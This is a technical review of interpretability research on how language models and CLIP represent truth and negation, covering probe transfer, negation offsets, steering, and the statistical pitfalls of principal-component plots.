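Bürger and colleagues used PCA to count the directions needed to represent truth, after removing most of the variation an ordinary PCA plot would show. They subtracted each dataset's average, which removed the topic and the overall effect of "not". They then averaged the true and false statements separately within each dataset, which largely cancelled variation unrelated to truth.

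This leaves twelve averaged vectors for the six affirmative datasets, and PC1 accounts for about 60% of their variance. When the six negated datasets are added, the first two components together account for more than 60%. PC1 then has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and PC2 has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with t_P. Adding German statements or statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component.

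Averaging leaves few points, which inflates the percentages of variance explained. Each dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, so after centring, its true and false averages are exact opposites and contribute a single direction. The six affirmative datasets can therefore vary in at most six directions, so PC1 must explain at least 17% of the variance. For all twelve datasets, the first two components together must also explain at least 17%. The reported shares are well above these minimums, so the agreement between topics is real.

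In the original vectors, the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance, so a scatterplot of unprocessed statements would probably not show them first. They also don't contain all the information about truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the vectors, a new direction still separated true from false statements about cities, though it did not separate them on other topics.

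### Why the product can come before truth

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, found the two directions in the opposite order. For the polarity results, Vicidomini wrote each fact in the four versions and took the vectors at the full stop from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The directions t_A and t_N are the differences between the average vectors of true and false statements, computed for affirmative and negated statements respectively. In layer 14, t_A had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so the truth directions for the two polarities were partly opposed.

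Vicidomini then looked for the leading direction without using polarity labels. The method takes the difference between the vectors of a true and a false statement in each pair, then applies singular value decomposition to these differences, which here amounts to PCA without centring. In a mixed set of affirmative and negated pairs, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

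We can derive this order from the lengths of the two directions. If both members of each pair have the same polarity, the difference between the true and the false member is proportional to t_A for an affirmative pair and to t_N for a negated one. With equally many pairs of each kind, the average of the products that determines the leading direction is proportional to

½(t_A t_Aᵀ + t_N t_Nᵀ) = t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ.

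If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, they are themselves the first two directions, and the longer one comes first. The cosine between t_A and t_N tells us which is longer:

cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

Setting this to −0.415 gives |t_P|²/|t_G|² = 1.415/0.585 = 2.42, so t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G and accounts for about 71% of their combined variance. This difference in length also explains the AUROC of 0.079, because t_A reverses the order of negated statements whenever t_P is longer than t_G.

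The ratio of 1.56 is an estimate. t_G and t_P are perpendicular only if t_A and t_N have the same length, and Vicidomini does not report those lengths. The derivation also ignores variation from fact to fact, which would keep the cosine of 0.959 from reaching 1. Finally, the cosine of −0.415 comes from layer 14, while the leading direction comes from layer 15. Still, t_P would have to shrink a good deal within one layer to become shorter than t_G.

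Vicidomini did not centre the differences. If Vicidomini had always subtracted the false member from the true one and then centred the differences, this would have removed their average, which is proportional to t_G. Only t_P would have remained, and it would have been the first principal component however short it was.

Vicidomini describes the result as recovering the polarity direction without polarity labels. Across the four versions, the recovered direction follows the product τp. It cannot be the effect of "not", because either both members of a pair contain the word or neither does, so its effect cancels in the difference. Taking the leading component as the direction of truth would give the direction that separates matching countries from mismatched ones. The leading component captures the largest effect in the data, and which effect is largest depends on the model, the layer and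 the choice of pairs. If each pair had consisted of a statement and its own negation, t_P would have cancelled instead, leaving n and t_G.

### Layer, size or training?

Later studies find that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements sometimes carries over to negated ones and sometimes reverses, but they disagree about why.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the difference to how capable the model is. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, for six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and five for Llama-3.1-70B, and succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter model. For most of the models, the choice of probe made little difference. They therefore dispute Levinstein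 and Herrmann's diagnosis and attribute the inconsistency to the language model rather than the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which can include results barely better than chance, and they tested only one layer of each model.

Whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends strongly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they performed well from the middle layers on.

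They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained:

| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Implied cosine of t_A and t_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 10% | about 38% | about −0.6 |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% | about 0 |
| Later | grows | shrinks | rises |

The last column applies the formula above, assuming the two directions are perpendicular. It gives the right pattern, with reversal in the early layers and successful transfer later. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture of Bürger and colleagues describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth. They also say the early probes mainly capture polarity. That is imprecise, since a probe that detected only polarity would score about 0.5 on negated statements. A score near 0 means the probe still detects whether Paris and France belong together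 but does not account for the "not".

This complicates the claim about capability, because Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, where t_G and t_P are about equally strong. Small differences between topics could then decide whether a probe transfers, so success on four of six topics is unsurprising. Their weaker models might have done better at a later layer. But Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out that larger models form a stable truth direction at an earlier layer.

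Training after pretraining may be a further cause. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared base models with versions fine-tuned on example dialogues. Laubrock trained probes on simple geographic statements, applied them to negated ones, and measured their sensitivity with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when they rank false statements above true ones. For OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) and Apertus 1.5 (8 billion), d′ was −1.28 and −1.43 in the base versions and +0.69 and +3.05 after fine-tuning. Laubrock interprets the base models' truth direction as recording whether the city and country belong together, regardless of negation, which is the product τp.

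Yet in both models, probes trained on negated statements perfectly separated true ones from false ones, before and after fine-tuning. So a model with a reversed score may still have combined the fact with the "not" and stored the result along a direction that a probe trained on affirmative statements does not use. This weakens the argument from capability, though only for two models. Laubrock also put a question before each statement and read the vectors at the end of the prompt, whereas Bürger and colleagues gave the model only the statement.

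Such a difference in the prompt can by itself change the truth directions a study finds. When Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the truth directions for simple and negated facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Two studies may therefore disagree about a model's truth direction because their prompts differ.

Negated statements may also be harder because they look less like the models' training text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) includes negation for this reason in a set of changes, alongside spelling mistakes and unusual word order. Unfamiliarity could explain scores that fall towards chance, but not an AUROC near 0, which requires the probe to distinguish true from false reliably and get the labels backwards.

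Truth directions carry over to some other logical forms more easily. Bao and colleagues trained probes on both affirmative and negated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" for three topics. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data improved results on both kinds of statement. In tests by Poulis and colleagues, transfer broke down when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" with lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

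## Testing whether the negation direction is the same for every expression

A negation direction fitted on some expressions may fail on others. To test this, let x_i be the vector of expression i, y_i the vector of its negation, and d_i = y_i − x_i the negation offset. Researchers can then measure consistency in five ways:

- The average cosine between offsets is the average of d_i·d_j / (|d_i||d_j|) over all pairs of different expressions. It is 1 if the offsets are parallel, and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated and have many dimensions.
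- The held-out share is the share of expressions with d_i·w > 0, where w is the average of the other expressions' offsets. Chance is 50%.
- Transfer is the AUROC of a direction w on subjects or phrasings that played no part in fitting it. This is the probability that w·y > w·x for a negated y and a plain x drawn at random.
- The double-negation ratio is |z_i − x_i| / |y_i − x_i|, where z_i is the vector of the double negation. It is 0 for a reflection, 1 for a projection and 2 for a translation.
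- Recovery uses two fitted functions, F from plain to negated vectors and G from negated to plain. On new expressions, G(F(x)) should be close to x. If negation is an involution, F(F(x)) should be too.

The held-out share compares each expression only with its own negation, while transfer also compares it with the negations of other expressions. In the earlier translation example, the plain expressions are at 0 and 10, and their negations are at 3 and 13. Both pairs move the right way, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because the negation at 3 lies below the plain expression at 10.

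The average cosine between pairs of offsets understates how closely the offsets follow their shared direction. If many offsets have an average pairwise cosine of c, their average cosine with the shared direction is about √c. The pairwise average also fails to detect reflections when plain expressions lie on both sides of the mirror, because half of the offsets then point the opposite way and the cosines of 1 and −1 nearly cancel. Averaging the squared cosines avoids this cancellation.

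### Three pairs that separate but disagree

Suppose the expressions a, b and c lie at (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), and their negations lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinates add up to −1 for each plain expression and 1 for each negated one, so a flat boundary separates the two groups.

The three offsets, (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), are perpendicular, so their average cosine is 0. The average offset of a and b is (1, 1, 0), and both c and ¬c have position 0 along it. A direction fitted on any two pairs therefore doesn't distinguish the third expression from its negation. If we swapped the labels of c and ¬c, another flat boundary would separate the new groups just as well.

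Negation in this example is a point reflection, so a network can apply the same rule to every expression even though the direction from an expression to its negation varies. If negation were a translation, the direction would be the same for every expression, but negating twice would not return to the original point.

### "X" and "not X" in an image-text model

OpenAI's CLIP model has one network that embeds images and another that embeds text in the same space. The dot product of the two embeddings, both of length 1, measures how well an image matches a caption. Models with this design are called dual encoders, and search systems use them to find images that fit a written query.

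Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, measured the offset from "X" to "not X" in CLIP for everyday objects such as dogs and cats. The offset is 31% as long as the embedding, and offsets for different objects have an average cosine of 0.62 (±0.09). Each offset therefore has a cosine of about 0.79 with the shared direction. That direction accounts for roughly 62% of the offset's squared length, and the rest varies from object to object.

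They then ranked photographs by their dot product with each offset. If the offset represents "not X", photographs without X should rank above those with X, and the ranking separated the two groups in this order with an AUROC of 0.70.

To compare phrasings, they removed the part of the negated caption's embedding that lies along the plain caption's embedding, then ranked photographs by the remainder, which they call the residual.

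| Phrasing | AUROC of the residual |
|---|---|
| "not a X" | 0.65 |
| "without a X" | 0.59 |
| "lacking a X" | 0.55 |
| "no X" | 0.53 |

"No X" performs barely better than chance, although it is a natural way to write a search query. Alshehri and colleagues compare how useful each phrasing's residual is but do not report the angles between the residuals, so "not" and "without" could move a caption in quite different directions.

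A consistent direction can also have the wrong meaning. For "neither A nor B", the residuals have an average cosine of 0.62 across pairs of objects, but they rank photographs the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.18. Alshehri and colleagues found that these residuals give higher scores to photographs that contain the named objects.

They also compared captions that should mean the same thing, such as "not without A" and "A". CLIP gave different scores to 90% of the equivalent captions. This is weak evidence about double negation, because only 100 of the 450 test items involve it and a score difference of just over 0.001 counts as a failure.

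### Why a consistent offset can leave retrieval wrong

Despite this fairly consistent offset, CLIP handles negated queries badly. When the query was "no X", photographs without X outscored photographs with X only 11.2% of the time. CLIP can recognise the objects, since photographs with X scored higher 88% of the time when the query was "a X".

Part of the explanation is the offset's length. If two embeddings of length 1 are 0.31 apart, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. A photograph with embedding v therefore gets the score

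v·E(not X) ≈ 0.95 × v·E(X) + v·r

where r is the residual, with a length of about 0.31. The first term still rewards photographs that contain X.

Alshehri and colleagues report that the dot product with the offset averages −0.017 for photographs with X and +0.008 for those without, which gives the correct photographs, those without X, an advantage of 0.025. If photographs with X score 0.06 higher than the others on the caption "X", they still score 0.035 higher on "not X". Lengthening the residual raised accuracy on negated queries from 12% to about 66%.

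A perfectly shared offset also could not exclude a particular object. Adding the same vector d to every negated caption adds v·d to a photograph's score, whether the query excludes dogs or cars. This would favour the same photographs for every negated query, so an offset that excludes dogs has to depend on "dog".

Another of their experiments supports this. When they ranked photographs for one object using another object's residual, the average AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.51. The useful information seems to be mostly in the part of the residual that differs between objects, even though the residuals have an average cosine of 0.65. That information is also weak for any single object, since the average residual did better than only about 80% of random directions perpendicular to the plain caption. A high average cosine is evidence that CLIP encodes "not" consistently, but that consistency helps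 little in finding the right pictures.

### Steering CLIP along one direction

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) used a shared direction inside CLIP's text network, before the final embedding. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions in varied wording, then trained a linear classifier on the vector of the end-of-caption token to distinguish the originals from the negated versions. At layer 4, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on the test captions for all three versions of CLIP.

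The classifier's weights give a direction u of length 1. For negated queries, the researchers changed the vector h at every layer to

(1 − α)h + α|h|u

with α = 0.13, the value that worked best. If h is perpendicular to u, this turns it by about 8.5 degrees. Although u does not depend on the query, later layers can combine the change with the rest of the caption, so its effect on the final embedding can depend on which object the caption excludes. A fixed offset added to the final embedding cannot do this.

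The method was tested on 25,000 photographs and 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. A separate image-text model checked whether the top photograph for each query matched it and did not show the excluded object.

| Size of the judging model | CLIP | CLIP trained on 12 million negation examples | CLIP with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 44.9% | 53.1% | 54.3% |
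| 8 billion | 46.0% | 55.9% | 53.7% |
| 4 billion | 46.9% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

Sammani and colleagues' claim that steering beats all the alternatives holds with all three judges for scores averaged over the top five photographs, but only with the largest judge for the top photograph alone. The gain over ordinary CLIP is clear in every case. On a second test, with only 10 queries about unusual scenes, the top image was right for 8 queries with steering and 6 without.

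The researchers report no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to u. The classifier could also be accurate because u represents some feature of the rewritten captions, such as their length, rather than negation. The researchers describe the two groups as only "somewhat separable" in a three-dimensional PCA plot of 197 examples.

ConCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on negated captions, shows why recovery matters. Sammani and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ConCLIP maps all negated captions to the same point, whatever object they exclude. A classifier could separate these captions from plain ones perfectly, but if "no dog" and "no car" have the same vector, no function could recover "dog" from one and "car" from the other. ConCLIP scored about 31% on the supermarket-style queries, well below ordinary CLIP.

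### Negating a verb and affirming it again

In *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025) tested recovery more directly with BERT, a language model that reads the words on both sides of each token. They used about 15,000 sentence pairs such as "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car". For each pair, they took the vectors of the verb ("buy" in this example), which depend on the surrounding sentence.

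They trained one network, the Negator, to turn a verb's affirmative vector into its negated vector, and another, the Affirmator, to do the reverse. The test verbs did not appear in training. They also trained a separate probe to identify polarity from BERT's original vectors, where it was about 96% accurate. The probe labelled 99.9% of the Negator's outputs as negated and 99.9% of the Affirmator's as affirmative, so both networks change polarity reliably for new verbs.

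The Negator's outputs preserve the rest of the vector less well. They have an average cosine of 0.79 with the true negated vector, while the original affirmative vector has a cosine of 0.96 with it, so leaving the affirmative vector unchanged would have given a closer match. Kletz and colleagues regard 0.79 as good because vectors of unrelated tokens are much further apart, but this is an easy standard because the affirmative and negated vectors are already so close. The probe's near-perfect score suggests that the Negator exaggerates polarity, since its outputs are easier to classify than real negated verbs.

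The Negator and the Affirmator each move vectors towards one polarity, whatever polarity the vectors start with. When the researchers applied the Negator to verbs that were already negated, the probe labelled 99.9% of the results as negated, whereas an involution would have made them affirmative. The Affirmator likewise kept 99.8% of affirmative verbs affirmative.

A translation would behave this way too. But the Negator received only affirmative verbs in training, where a translation and a reflection can give the same results, so the training data did not favour the reflection, which undoes itself when applied twice. The experiment shows that these two networks are not involutions, but not whether BERT represents double negation correctly. Sentences with two negations would test that directly. Another option is to fit a single reflection to both directions of change and test it on new verbs.

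Kletz and colleagues also say that the Affirmator undoes the Negator. This is plausible for polarity, but they do not report the distance between x and Affirmator(Negator(x)), and their probe cannot test whether the rest of the vector is restored. When they tried to invert the Negator, they found that the Negator always contained at least one non-invertible matrix, so it can lose information that no Affirmator could restore.

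In another experiment, they trained a Negator on masked words and applied it before BERT's final prediction. On one set of negated facts, BERT gave the word that would complete the affirmative sentence 57.7% of the time. Applying the Negator five times reduced this to 19.8%, but the new answers were often strange. For "A beagle is not a type of", the prediction changed from "dog" to "person", and for "Birds cannot", it changed from "fly" to "property".

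### Single coordinates and opposite words

A consistent direction can involve every coordinate of a vector or only a few. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, looked for individual coordinates that change with negation. They compared BERT's embeddings of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful." They gave each coordinate an importance score from 0 to 1, based mainly on whether it shifts the same way across pairs. Thirteen coordinates scored at least 0.8, and one scored 0.9987.

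However, Karwa and Singh averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each sentence, including "not". Suppose a sentence has m tokens with average vector x, and inserting "not", with vector v, leaves the other tokens' vectors unchanged. The average then moves by

(v − x) / (m + 1).

If v has an unusually high value in some coordinate, that coordinate rises in almost every sentence. The shift would be consistent even if no other word's vector reflected the negation.

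Their data also include pairs in which the inserted word is an intensifier, as in "The task is surprisingly easy". Using only the highest-scoring coordinates, a classifier distinguished sentences with and without the intensifier 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.3% for negation, so high accuracy is not specific to "not". The coordinate with the clearest shift differs between the two sets, which is some evidence that the negation coordinate does not merely reflect the presence of an extra word.

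Karwa and Singh found even more high-scoring coordinates, over 20, for a property they call polarity, but this property concerns opposites, as in "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam".

Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in pairs of antonyms and pairs of synonyms, using five embedding models. The differences formed a swirl when projected with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together that can bend the space. Antonyms and synonyms fell largely in different parts of the swirl. PCA showed no such pattern for most of the models.

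A linear classifier could not tell antonym differences from synonym differences, with accuracies between 0.47 and 0.52. This does not rule out a shared direction for opposites, because the result may depend on the order of the words in each pair. "Hot" minus "cold" points the opposite way from "cold" minus "hot". If the order is arbitrary, antonym differences lie on both sides of zero, and no flat boundary can separate them from synonym differences clustered around zero. Luisto does not say how the words are ordered. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, reached accuracies of 0.64 to 0.85 on pairs of new words.

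There is little reason to expect different pairs of opposites to share an offset, because "hot" and "cold" differ in temperature, while "tall" and "short" differ in height.

### Separating negation from the word "not"

A direction can pass the consistency tests even if it only reflects the presence of the token "not". Inserting "not" also moves every later token by one position, which is one reason Vicidomini made false statements by changing a content word instead. The shift matters especially in BERT and CLIP, which add a position-dependent vector to each input token. The end-of-caption token in the steering study can therefore carry information about the caption's length before the first layer.

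Matched insertions remove this difference. "The door is not open" has the same number of words as "The door is now open", so a researcher can compare them directly after checking that the model also splits them into the same number of tokens. Using several inserted words, such as "now", "still" and "very", keeps the result from depending on the features of any one word.

Another control places the negation outside the relevant clause. "The man who did not call is in France" contains "not" but affirms that the man is in France. Kletz and colleagues cite their earlier finding that how well negation can be detected from a token's vector depends on whether the token is within the negation's scope, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. This suggests that the model does more than register "not" somewhere in the sentence. Alshehri and colleagues' instructions for parsing captions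 include other useful cases, such as "no fewer than 3 dogs" and "no smoking sign", where "no" does not mean that the dogs or the sign are absent.

Prefixes and suffixes can express negation without a separate word. If a direction fitted on "not able" also distinguishes "unable" from "able", it detects more than the word "not". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, collected 167 words with negating prefixes or suffixes, including "unable" and "uncomfortable". They gave models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. On a test of questions about negated text, BERT's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the training used prefixes and suffixes, and to 48.3% when it used single words such as "not". This result concerns training and performance rather than directions, but it suggests that the types of negation are not interchangeable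 for a model.

Failure to transfer to such words would be harder to interpret, because "unhappy" and "not happy" differ in meaning.

To measure how well a method can score by chance, researchers randomly swap the labels within each pair and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. When Vicidomini did this 200 times for truth, the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.588 rather than 0.5, because the method picks the highest-scoring of many layers. The real labels gave 0.938. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses 2,000 such swaps to test whether superficial features, including negation words, reveal the true answers in the TruthfulQA benchmark.

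The shuffled-label baseline cannot rule out a detector for the word "not", because only the real labels match the presence of that word. The other controls are still needed.

The token at which a researcher reads the vector also affects the result. Vicidomini compared true and false statements that differ in their last word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". With a full stop at the end, both statements have the same final token, and the AUROC at the embedding layer was 0.500, as it should be before the model has processed the sentence. Without the full stop, the final token is the answer word, which leaked into the measurement and raised the average AUROC across six models to 0.534.

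The leak had a larger effect on the apparent geometry. With the full stop, a probe using the whole vector beat a single truth direction by 0.094 on average. Without it, the gap fell to 0.016, so truth looked almost one-dimensional. A study of negation can use the same control by reading a final token that both sentences share. In models like BERT and CLIP, the sentences also need to be the same length.

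### Signed numbers

The same tests apply to 3 and −3, although the language-model studies of numbers described earlier cover only non-negative integers.

If the model stores the sign in a separate direction, the offsets from 3 to −3 and from 7 to −7 should be parallel and equally long. If it places numbers along a line and reflects them through zero, the offsets should also be parallel, but their lengths should be in the ratio 6 to 14. The average cosine between offsets is 1 in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the lengths. For numbers on a circle, where some offsets point the opposite way from others, the squared cosines would be more informative.

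The minus sign needs its own control, with another symbol inserted in its place. "+3" can serve as the control for "−3" because it has the same number of symbols. "8 − 3" contains a minus sign but no negative number, so it can help separate the effect of the symbol from that of a negative value. Embedding "−(−3)" would then test whether a second minus sign brings the vector back towards that of 3.

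## How a principal-component plot can mislead

To make a principal-component plot, a researcher picks some expressions, centres their vectors and discards all but two components. Each of these steps can produce or exaggerate a pattern that looks like negation.

### Centring creates opposites

If there are only two vectors, p and q, subtracting their mean leaves (p − q)/2 and (q − p)/2, which are exact opposites whatever p and q are. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. After centring, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

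Centring has a weaker effect on cosines when there are more vectors. For n perpendicular vectors of equal length, it changes the cosines between them from 0 to −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three vectors. But the averages of two groups of equal size always lie at opposite positions about the overall mean, however many vectors the groups contain. So if a plot has equal numbers of plain and negated expressions, their averages being opposite is not a finding.

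*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) points out that zero on a principal axis is only the average of the collected vectors. It moves when a researcher adds examples. To test for opposition without relying on this average, researchers can calculate cosines from the raw vectors. If there is a natural centre, such as the vector for the number zero, they can measure opposition from there.

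### Plus and minus in a 2026 preprint

A plot in *The Geometry of Logic* is open to this objection. The paper's networks work out sums such as 12 + 3 − 5. Each number's size goes straight into a reserved coordinate, and four other coordinates hold a learned vector for the token's type (number, plus or minus). The plot shows the principal components of these three type vectors. Plus and minus lie at opposite ends of the first axis, with the number type between them. According to the preprint, this confirms that the network does signed arithmetic by learning opposed directions for inverse operations.

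The plot would look much the same if plus and minus were perpendicular. Suppose plus is (1, 0), minus is (0, 1) and the number type is (0, 0). PC1 then places plus at 0.71, minus at −0.71 and the number type at 0, and accounts for 75% of the variance. PC2 accounts for the rest, because three points always lie in a plane.

The preprint gives the vectors before centring: (0.50, −0.59, −0.67, −0.51) for plus and (−0.80, 0.81, 0.83, 0.79) for minus. Their cosine is −0.995. Two random directions in four dimensions are this close to opposite only about once in 4,300 tries, so the opposition is real and centring did not create it.

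The evidence that this opposition implements signed arithmetic is much weaker:

- Ten networks with learned type vectors reached the same error as networks with fixed, perpendicular vectors for plus and minus. Opposition is therefore unnecessary for the task.
- The preprint traces through the weights how a network replaces a number with its negative. But it does this for networks with fixed type vectors, not for the ones in the plot.
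- Opposition also appears in a task without inverse operations, where the network adds up items from one category and ignores items from two others. From the published averages, the counted category has a cosine of about −0.999 with each ignored category, although ignoring an item is not the negative of counting it.

A simpler explanation for the opposite type vectors is that the network has to make a two-way choice. It uses a gate that opens or closes depending on w·x + b, where x holds the type coordinates, w is a vector of weights and b is a number. If two type vectors have length 1, their values of w·x can differ by at most √2|w| when the vectors are perpendicular and 2|w| when they are opposite. Opposite vectors therefore make two types easiest for the gate to distinguish, whatever the types are. The plot also contains no vectors for particular numbers, so it can't show how the network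 represents −5 relative to 5.

### Three pairs are too few

Suppose a plot shows three pairs of points, with the members of each pair opposite each other about the centre. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label one member of each pair "negative". Any line through the centre that misses the points has one member of each pair on each side. Turning the line through a full circle gives six different choices of "negative" points, so a line can separate the "negative" points from the others for 6 of the 8 labellings, and even random labels would produce a clean split 75% of the time.

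| Opposed pairs | Possible labellings | Labellings a line can separate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 6% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 26 | 0.3% |

Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For n pairs in d dimensions, with no special alignment among them, it is

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For three pairs in three dimensions this gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a flat boundary can separate every labelling. In 64 dimensions, the size of the embeddings in the 2017 expression plot, a boundary exists for every labelling of up to 64 pairs and for half the labellings of 128 pairs.

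A clean split in the plot is therefore stronger evidence than a clean split in the full space, if the plot has enough pairs. With 13 pairs, the number of Boolean formulas in the slides for the 2017 plot, a clean split is unlikely to be luck, but the choice of formulas could well explain it.

A clean split is more likely to appear by chance if the researcher looks at several plots. With five pairs, a random labelling splits cleanly in one given plot 31% of the time. If plots of PC1 with PC2, PC1 with PC3 and PC2 with PC3 were independent, at least one would show a clean split about two-thirds of the time. The remedy is to choose the pairs and components in advance, then compare the split with a shuffled-label baseline. Shuffling the labels takes little compute because it doesn't change the points' positions.

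### Noise in many dimensions

Noise can also produce a component that looks important. Take 100 vectors with 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate an independent random number with variance 1. The true variance is 1 in every direction. But 100 centred points can vary in at most 99 directions, and these must hold the whole variance of about 4,096, so the average component has a variance of about 41. The largest has about

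(1 + √(4,096/100))² = 7.4² ≈ 55.

Now suppose the vectors also vary along one real direction, such as a negation offset, which adds a variance of ℓ. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model, a name Iain Johnstone introduced in 2001. Let γ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of points, here 40.96. According to the standard results for large samples in many dimensions, PC1 carries information about the real direction only if ℓ is greater than √γ = 6.4. Above that threshold, the squared cosine between PC1 and the real direction is about

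(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ).

At ℓ = 12.8, twice the threshold, the squared cosine is 0.75/4.2 = 0.18, so the cosine is only 0.42. PC1 then has a variance of about 58, hardly more than the 55 that pure noise produces.

When half of the expressions are negated, a constant offset d adds a variance of |d|²/4, so the threshold for PCA to detect it corresponds to an offset of length about 5.1. PCA would miss a shorter offset, but we could still find it using labels. At the threshold, the direction from the average plain vector to the average negated vector has a cosine of about 0.37 with the true offset, which is enough to separate new plain and negated expressions with an AUROC of about 0.91.

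The threshold of 6.4 is only a guide, because real representations are not uniform noise. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the variance falls from one component to the next in two families of language models, and found that the geometry passes through three phases during pretraining.

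To estimate the noise level for real data, a researcher can shuffle each coordinate separately across the expressions and repeat the PCA. Shuffling preserves the variance of each coordinate but breaks the relations between coordinates. If PC1 is no larger in the real data than in the shuffled data, its size is not evidence that the coordinates are related.

### Stretching an axis

PCA also depends on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose a, −a, b and −b have the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so PC1 separates a and −a from b and −b. If we multiply the second coordinate by 4, its variance rises to 16. PC1 now separates a and b from their negations and accounts for 64% of the variance. The cosine between a and −a falls from 0.8 to −0.28.

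Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 4 need not change the network's output. If a later layer multiplies that coordinate by a weight of 1, changing the weight to ¼ cancels the stretch. More generally, if a layer computes Wx, replacing every x by Ax and W by WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, changes nothing downstream, because WA⁻¹Ax = Wx. Two networks could therefore produce identical outputs for every input, even if negation is PC1 in one and PC2 in the other.

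In a language model's last step, the probability of each next token depends on the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probabilities stay the same if any invertible matrix multiplies the token vectors and its inverse transpose multiplies the context vectors.

The angles in a principal-component plot depend on the choice of inner product, a rule that combines two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one of many. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue that using it needs a justification, since the model's outputs do not determine which inner product to use. They propose a "causal inner product", under which two concepts are perpendicular if they can vary independently,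 as a noun's number and its language can. They estimate it from the covariance of the token vectors, which amounts to stretching the space until the tokens vary equally in all directions. A PCA of the whole vocabulary then has no leading component.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) disputes their evidence for this particular inner product, arguing that some of the perpendicular arrangements in follow-up work arise trivially in high dimensions. Golechha and colleagues found the same arrangements with random, untrained token vectors. In the model's 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so chance alone makes them nearly perpendicular. Even if the objection is right, the ordinary dot product still lacks a justification. The objection also does not apply to opposite directions,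 because random directions in so many dimensions are almost never opposite.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates they survive. Cosines and leading principal components survive rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not stretching. The same reasoning sorts claims about negation:

| Finding | After any invertible linear change of coordinates |
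|---|---|
| A flat boundary separates plain from negated | Still true |
| All negation offsets are parallel | Still true |
| A second negation returns every vector | Still true |
| Each pair is opposite about one shared centre | Still true |
| The offsets have an average cosine of 0.6 | May change |
| Negation is PC1 | May change |
| PC1 accounts for 60% of the variance | May change |

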